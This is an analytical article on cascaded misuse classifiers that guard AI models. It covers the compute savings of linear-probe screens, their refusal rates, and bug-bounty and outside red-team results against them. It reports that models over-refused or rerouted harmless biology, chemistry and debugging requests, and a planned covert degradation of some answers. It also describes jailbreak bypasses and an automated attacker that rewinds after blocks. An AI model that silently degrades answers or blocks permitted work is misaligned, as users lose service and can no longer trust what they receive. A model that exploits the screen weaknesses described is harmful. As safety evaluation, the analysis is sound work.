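Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, and the table gives 150/3.5, or 43. Because the probe escalates only 5.5 percent of traffic, the second stage uses 18 times less compute than it would if it ran on everything. The remaining factor of about 2.3 comes from a newer model and better software, which reduced the compute needed to run the second stage.

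They put that second factor at 3, but their other figures imply 2.3. The first cascade used 27.8 units of compute on the table's scale, which was 0.433 times what its second stage would use alone, so the second stage alone would use about 64. The older exchange classifier used 150, which is 2.3 times as much.

In a separate analysis of recorded exchanges, a probe cascade detected more attacks than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. Since the first stage uses almost no compute, this implies that the cascade escalated about 1 percent of exchanges. The production system escalates more than five times that share, so the eighteenfold reduction in compute is a better guide to what a company might expect.

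Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1 percent to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for Sonnet 4.5, the model the system was built for, because Sonnet needs less compute than Opus and the second stage uses the same amount either way.

### Who still gets refused

The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting users. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the system marked 0.05 percent of Sonnet 4.5 traffic for refusal. Anthropic describes this as the rate on harmless queries, but the figure covers all traffic. The two rates are nearly the same if harmful exchanges are rare. If ten exchanges in a million were harmful, at least 490 of the 500 marked for refusal would be harmless.

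Anthropic also describes the probe cascade's refusal rate of 0.050 percent as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent of its original system. The drop is 32 percent when measured against the rebuilt version of that system, which refused 0.073 percent. The cascade before the probe was added refused less, at 0.036 percent, or about 140 fewer refusals per million exchanges. These comparisons are loose because the figures for the older systems come from their first week in use, at other times, and the models they guarded were different. Still, nothing in the data suggests that the probe lowered refusals, though it achieved a similar rate with much less computation.

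A low average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language model classifiers did. If the system refused 0.05 percent of exchanges overall, and life scientists sent 1 percent of the traffic but received half of the refusals, it would refuse 2.5 percent of their exchanges. The second stage should remove some of these false alarms, but the probe still supplies 55 percent of the final score, and Cunningham and colleagues don't report a refusal rate on scientific requests for the complete system.

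### Is it harder to break?

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust they tested. They offered attackers up to $35,000 and gave them eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of these questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts.

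One is a very small number from which to estimate a rate. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the highest expected count that is still reasonably compatible with finding one or none is the λ that solves

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025.

The solution is 5.57. The lowest value, from the matching condition for finding one or more, is 0.025. Dividing both by 0.198 million attempts gives a 95 percent interval of 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million. The same method gives the other intervals.

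| System | Serious vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade, language model first | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade, linear probe first | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

Attackers found six vulnerabilities across the two cascades, and 26 percent of the queries went to the probe cascade. If the two were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 26 percent chance of being in the probe cascade, and the chance of finding no more than one there would be 51 percent. The data are compatible with the probe cascade being far more robust than the other, and also with its being five times easier to break. If the true rates were 5.1 and 8.8 per million, confirming the difference would take between seven and eight million queries against each system.

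Even the gap between the probe cascade and the oldest design could be due to chance. If the two were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the probe cascade would still occur about 15 percent of the time. There is stronger evidence that reading the whole exchange improves robustness. The three systems that do this had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction between 4 and 5 percent of the time.

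These calculations treat every query as independent, but one skilled attacker may send thousands of related ones, so the true uncertainty is larger. The researchers also changed the rules before testing the cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading criteria, replaced their API credits with access that didn't require credits, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question. Both cascades were tested under the new rules, so the changes mainly affect comparisons with the two older systems.

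The other measures of robustness add little. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the first in any other system. But the final system had only one known vulnerability, and the shortest of five or thirteen discovery times will tend to be lower than a single one. The average discovery time for the language model cascade was 33 hours.

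No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the language model cascade either, but expert attackers outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty of this size can therefore miss weaknesses that determined experts would find.

The attacks support a narrower conclusion, that the probe is useful as a first-pass screen even if it adds no robustness of its own. Screening with the probe took one-eighth of the compute, and nearly 200,000 attack attempts revealed no sign of a collapse in robustness.

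### Google's cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues use a two-threshold cascade to screen prompts for cyberattacks. The probe alone decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one. For cases in between, the language model's answer replaces the probe's score, whereas Anthropic's system averages the two. The probe uses their rolling attention design, which is not linear, so the results may not carry over to a linear probe.

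The method for choosing the thresholds starts with every prompt assigned to the language model, then reassigns prompts to the probe in batches from either end of the probe's ranking. Suppose the probe makes one error on the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts and the language model makes three. Reassigning these prompts saves 1,000 calls and removes two errors. On the next 1,000, the probe might make five more errors than the language model, so a team would reassign them only to save money. At each step, the method reassigns whichever batch, from the top or the bottom, adds the least error per call saved. Total error falls as long as the probe makes fewer errors than the language model on the prompts it takes over, so a cascade can be more accurate than either classifier alone.

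Kramár and colleagues report that, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, error was lowest when the probe sent it about 8 percent of prompts. This combination had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget.

The cost formula doesn't reproduce that saving. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. Elsewhere the paper gives the share as about 3 percent, which would reduce the cost to about a thirty-third. Prompt length may explain the difference. Some prompts contain nearly a million tokens, so if the probe classifies most of the long ones without Flash, Flash processes a much smaller share of the tokens than of the prompts. For traffic like this, f should be the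 share of tokens escalated.

The gain in accuracy is uncertain too. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of their confidence intervals overlap. They also chose the best operating point by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes its performance look somewhat better than it would be on new prompts. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one setting.

The error bars also can't be used to tell whether the cascade really beats Flash, because the researchers calculate them by approximating the cascade's error as a weighted average of the errors of its two parts. With published errors of 2.64 percent for the probe and 2.04 percent for Flash, and 8 percent of prompts going to Flash, this gives 2.59 percent. A weighted average can never be lower than both of its parts, but the researchers claim that the cascade's error is lower than both. The approximation would be right if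 the system picked prompts for Flash at random, but it picks the ones where the probe is unsure, and the whole benefit comes from that choice. The evidence for the large cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

### Which cases should go to the second stage?

McKenzie and colleagues used a third rule for their high-stakes conversations. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. Combined with the probe in this way, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did as well reading 40 percent of the conversations as it did alone reading all of them. Across the stronger language models, adding the probe typically cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to three.

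A fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters performed worse than the probe, but combining the two gave better results than the probe alone. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that probes and language models make different mistakes. The exception was the strongest language model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Combining it with the probe reduced the computation needed but didn't improve its accuracy.

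Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the boundary between the classes lay near the median and the middle of the ranking was a sensible place to look. In live traffic with ten harmful exchanges in a million a day, the median exchange is plainly harmless. A system that sent the middle 10 percent to the second stage would check 100,000 harmless exchanges a day and miss all ten harmful ones, because a good probe would have ranked them near the top. A company using this rule would need to move the band to the scores where harmful and harmless exchanges mix.

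Using the screen this way would also require deciding how wide a band of scores to send for a closer look. Because the probe misses more than half of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1 percent, McKenzie and colleagues suggest using it as a first filter at rates of 20 to 40 percent, where it catches far more. Although the probe itself uses almost no compute, at those rates it reduces the second stage's compute only by a factor of two and a half to five, compared with eighteen in Anthropic's system.

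## How have deployed systems with a cheap first stage performed?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems and as Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 was released behind a two-stage screen meant to withhold the model's most dangerous skills in hacking and biology. Anthropic has changed the screen several times since then. Its announcements and some outside tests describe in fair detail how the screen has worked, but they reveal much less about the first stage on its own.

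### The screen on Claude Fable 5

For cybersecurity, a probe reads Fable 5's activations on all traffic and escalates anything that looks suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic modelled this design on its January cascade, which used a linear probe, but doesn't state in the system card whether Fable 5's probe is also linear.

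The company trained the classifiers on harmful cybersecurity exchanges that it had collected and altered to imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then repeatedly added attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, where the model works through many steps with software tools, because it considers them the main route to widespread abuse.

Most interfaces reroute flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually gives the user a worse answer instead of none. An attacker who triggers a flag can still use Opus 4.8, but it has its own safeguards and is much less dangerous than Mythos 5. When Anthropic switched off the safeguards and asked both models to attack known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent.

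### How it held up against attackers

Anthropic tested the screen on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Five attempts at each flaw, in two versions of the test, make 410 episodes of up to 300 turns each. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, after 27 turns on average. The second stage receives only what the probe escalates, so the probe must have escalated at least 99.3 percent of the episodes.

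This is a high recall, but a long episode gives the probe many chances to raise a flag. If every turn had the same independent chance of triggering one, an average of 27 turns would imply a chance of about 1 in 27, or 3.7 percent, per turn. Such a screen would miss a single answer 96 percent of the time but would almost never miss an episode of 300 turns. The real chance can't be constant, since a model may spend its first turns harmlessly reading code. Still, recall measured on whole episodes is weak evidence of how well the screen catches one short answer. Anthropic also doesn't report how much of an exploit the model had built before the flag.

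A second test used an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse. It tried to get other models to complete a set of short hacking tasks and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacker completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target and 57 percent with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5 percent with Fable 5. Opus-level models could usually do these tasks, so the drop reflects the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. However, the drop includes the effect of the model's own refusals as well as both stages of the screen.

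Outside testers got these results:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | About two more days | Several steps of some longer tasks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
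| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, by the time Anthropic published the card. The institute was still testing and warned that its times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models. Unlike real attackers, the bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface (API) or rewind a conversation after a block.

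The institute got single answers within hours but could not reliably complete long tasks, which fits the arithmetic above. Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single harmful requests, even when the partner applied 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The results probably differ because the institute developed a new attack. Known jailbreaks are easy to include in training data, and resisting them is little evidence that a system will resist unfamiliar ones.

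### What the screen cost ordinary users

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that less than 5 percent of sessions had any rerouting. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. For the time being, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

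The 5 percent isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of traffic that the January system marked for refusal, because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, rerouting 5 percent of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26 percent of exchanges. That would be about five times the January rate, though this screen covers far more subjects.

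The share of questions flagged also varied widely between tasks, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, includes tests of Fable 5 by Vals AI, an independent tester. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, the second highest of any model. The score was 55.56 percent, which ranked 94th, when every flag counted as a failure. If the two models were about equally accurate on these questions, the screen must have flagged about 40 percent of them. But on the overall Vals Index, counting flags as failures lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent.

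Exam scores can hide the performance lost when the screen diverts questions to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is good at exam questions. The loss is clearer on long agentic tasks. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks the screen diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so switching models may not explain the whole gap.

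Anthropic's own test of excessive refusals misses much of this. According to its system card, Fable 5 refused only 0.01 percent of harmless but sensitive requests when used without a system prompt. Anthropic ran this test with model switching on, so a harmless request that Opus 4.8 answered presumably counted as a success.

Users quickly noticed the filters, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described the range of biology questions that triggered a switch as "sometimes comically" broad. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that examples of flagged requests were already spreading online and that the filters appeared "quite sensitive".

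A different safeguard caused more anger. Anthropic planned to subtly lower the quality of answers to requests that seemed aimed at building frontier language models, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The cybersecurity and biology filters tell users when a request is switched to another model, but users wouldn't know that an answer had been degraded. They couldn't report false positives, so the company would lose one of its main ways of finding them.

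Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time can't detect. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because running them would have meant handing over its private questions.

### Suspension, return and the safety margin

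Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic treats the bypass as minor because it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

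According to the same announcement, Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. It calls this band of probably harmless requests a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks, because an attack that shifts a request's score only slightly may get a borderline harmless request past the screen, but not a seriously harmful one.

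A toy model illustrates the drawback of a margin. In this model, the scores of harmless requests about computer security follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests follow the same curve with a mean of 4.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

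Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 prevents 1.7 misses per hundred harmful requests and adds 4.4 false alarms per hundred harmless ones. Lowering it again to 1.0 prevents only 0.5 more misses and adds 9.2 more false alarms. Catching the last few attacks without so many false alarms requires a classifier that separates the two groups better. If the mean score for harmful requests were 5 instead of 4, a threshold of 2.0 would miss 0.1 percent of them and still flag only 2.3 percent of harmless requests.

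### The August retraining and later versions

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on August 7 cut biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because otherwise it would have had to delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. For the August update, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

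With the new classifier, questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork mostly reached Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no recall figure for either version. Some of the 85 percent may therefore have come from missing more of this content.

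Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with the same biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports a wider cybersecurity margin, because the model is better at hacking, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier would make both possible. In the toy model, moving the harmful mean from 4 to 5 and the threshold from 1.0 to 1.5 increases the distance between the threshold and the typical attack, while false alarms fall from 15.9 to 6.7 percent. But Anthropic also lets every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, and a more permissive rule reduces flags even if the classifier is no better.

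Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so any consistent difference between their scores should come from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, points to a 5.1-point gap in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench results and attributes it to cybersecurity safeguards firing on unrelated tasks. The weaker fallback model presumably completes some of the diverted tasks, so the screen probably flags more than 5.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks. The post also notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests on Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Rerouting inconveniences innocent users less than refusal does, but it makes the safety of the whole system depend partly on the model that receives the flagged requests.

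Mythos 5.1 may have received less outside scrutiny. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the UK AI Security Institute did not take part in pre-release testing of the model, the first time Anthropic had left it out.

In October Anthropic described another low-compute layer, which it had been running since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation, and Claude replies with a few tokens. This takes little extra compute because the server still holds the model's record of the conversation. The method resembles the suffix probe from the 2025 study, except that the model writes out its verdict instead of a linear classifier reading it from the activations.

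Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that, on Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. The method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is direct evidence of misses on live traffic. But the method covers the company's whole usage policy, so some of that misuse may have been of kinds that the probe never had to detect.

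Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, released on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) directs organizations with legitimate work in these fields to two verification programmes, which the company had recently expanded. Approved organizations can use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

### Boundary, margin or policy?

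A chemistry student whose question is rerouted to a weaker model can't tell whether the classifier misjudged the question, Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low, or the written policy required the classifier to flag all chemistry. The policy is the most likely explanation for most of the biology and chemistry flags in June, because Anthropic had decided to reroute most requests on those subjects.

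The term "false positive" can therefore mean two things. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic applies it to uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, rerouting a harmless chemistry question in June was often not a false positive. It was still an error for the student, and it would count as a false positive in most studies of probes.

The August retraining supports this explanation. Anthropic describes new rules, new data and a retrained classifier, but no change of architecture. If a straight boundary, or any other limit on what the classifier could represent, had caused most of the unwanted flags, new rules and data would not have removed 85 percent of the rerouting. This reasoning fails if Anthropic also raised the threshold and accepted more misses. Its diagram of the update shows the boundary moving towards harmful content, but not how much of the movement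 came from a better classifier and how much from a smaller margin.

In cybersecurity, the policy and the margin are harder to tell apart. After the July relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers are meant to do in four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for now |
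| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying for a certificate | Allow, apart from errors and the safety margin |

Anthropic recognizes that whether penetration testing is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. In the earlier XOR example, a request was harmless only if the tester's permission matched the target, a pattern that a straight boundary couldn't represent. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all penetration testing regardless of permission, so they don't need to represent that pattern. Anthropic uses verification programmes to check who is asking, but the policy also denies help to every authorized tester who hasn't been through verification.

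Low-risk dual use overlaps heavily with the safety margin, so a request of this kind may be flagged because of its category, the threshold or both. Anthropic could create a margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling borderline requests as harmful in the training data. The two methods can produce the same flags, and Anthropic doesn't say which it uses.

The rise in flags on debugging after July looks more like a limit of the classifier, because the policy explicitly allows debugging. Linear classifiers are prone to this problem. By the logistic regression update given earlier, one training step on a harmful example x changes the score of any other prompt z by

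η(1 − p)(x·z + 1),

where η is the step size, p is the current estimated probability that x is harmful, and the 1 comes from the change in the bias. Training the classifier to block one technique therefore also raises the score of every prompt whose activations point in a broadly similar direction, and debugging a program has a good deal in common with searching it for weaknesses. More examples of harmless debugging would push those scores down again, but with a straight boundary this also lowers the scores of some attacks. A curved boundary has more freedom to raise one region and leave its neighbours alone.

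But Anthropic doesn't state whether it retrained the probe, the second-stage language model or both. A language model can learn a complicated decision boundary and still fail to distinguish the two activities, since a defender and an attacker may type the same words. The larger margin could also have turned a small rise in scores into a large rise in flags.

Anthropic published the weights for the January cascade but not for the Fable 5 screen, so outsiders can't tell how often the probe overrides the second stage either. To separate the causes, Anthropic would need to publish recall and false positive rates for each category at several thresholds, along with how often the second stage alone would have let a blocked request through. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes trained on the same labels would then isolate the effect of the boundary's shape. In the academic comparison described earlier,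 curved boundaries gained at most 1.35 points on new harmful prompts, which is small next to an 85 percent cut from new rules and data.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's topic classifier for GPT-5.6 is about as broad as Fable 5's biology screen was at launch, but its flags only trigger a check by a second model. A student's question about a virus takes OpenAI some extra computation and then usually gets a normal answer, whereas in June a Fable 5 user who asked the same question lost access to the model.

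OpenAI reports recall for its whole system of 94.8 percent in biology and 80.6 percent in cybersecurity, so the first-stage classifiers together must have caught at least those shares of the harmful messages in the test sets. Either stage could have missed the rest. These figures aren't comparable with Fable 5's 407 out of 410, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, while ExploitBench consists of long, undisguised attacks.

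Kramár and colleagues give more technical detail about Google's probes than the other two companies give about their own, but the error rates they report come from test datasets rather than real Gemini traffic. The best-performing designs are nonlinear, so Google's deployment is stronger evidence for low-compute probes in general than for linear ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
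| First stage | Probe on activations, linear in the January system | Topic classifier, alongside classifiers that read activations | Probe on activations, nonlinear in the best designs |
| Second stage | Language model, combined with the probe's verdict | Language model trained on the safety policy | Language model for uncertain cases, in the research study |
| Detection | 407 of 410 exploit episodes | 94.8% in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | Error rates on five collections of attacks |
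| Effect on users | Rerouting in under 5% of sessions at launch | A warning to expect some delays and interruptions | False positive rates on four collections of harmless prompts |

None of these figures is the first stage's own miss rate on live traffic.

### The November release pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, disclosed in an essay on slowing AI development that the company had recently stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches. Fable 5.2 had been available since November 9, so the decision seems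 to concern stronger models that the public has not yet seen.

The pause is separate from the six-week delay in the headline. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, and that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

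In June, Anthropic had faced a similar problem with biology and released Fable 5 behind a classifier that blocked almost the whole subject. In November, it held the models back. This may be because a wider margin helps only against attacks that change a request's score slightly, and a more capable model makes each remaining miss more dangerous. In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't say whether the classifiers missed too many attacks, broke too easily under pressure or flagged too many harmless requests, or whether the weakness was in the probe or in the language model behind it.
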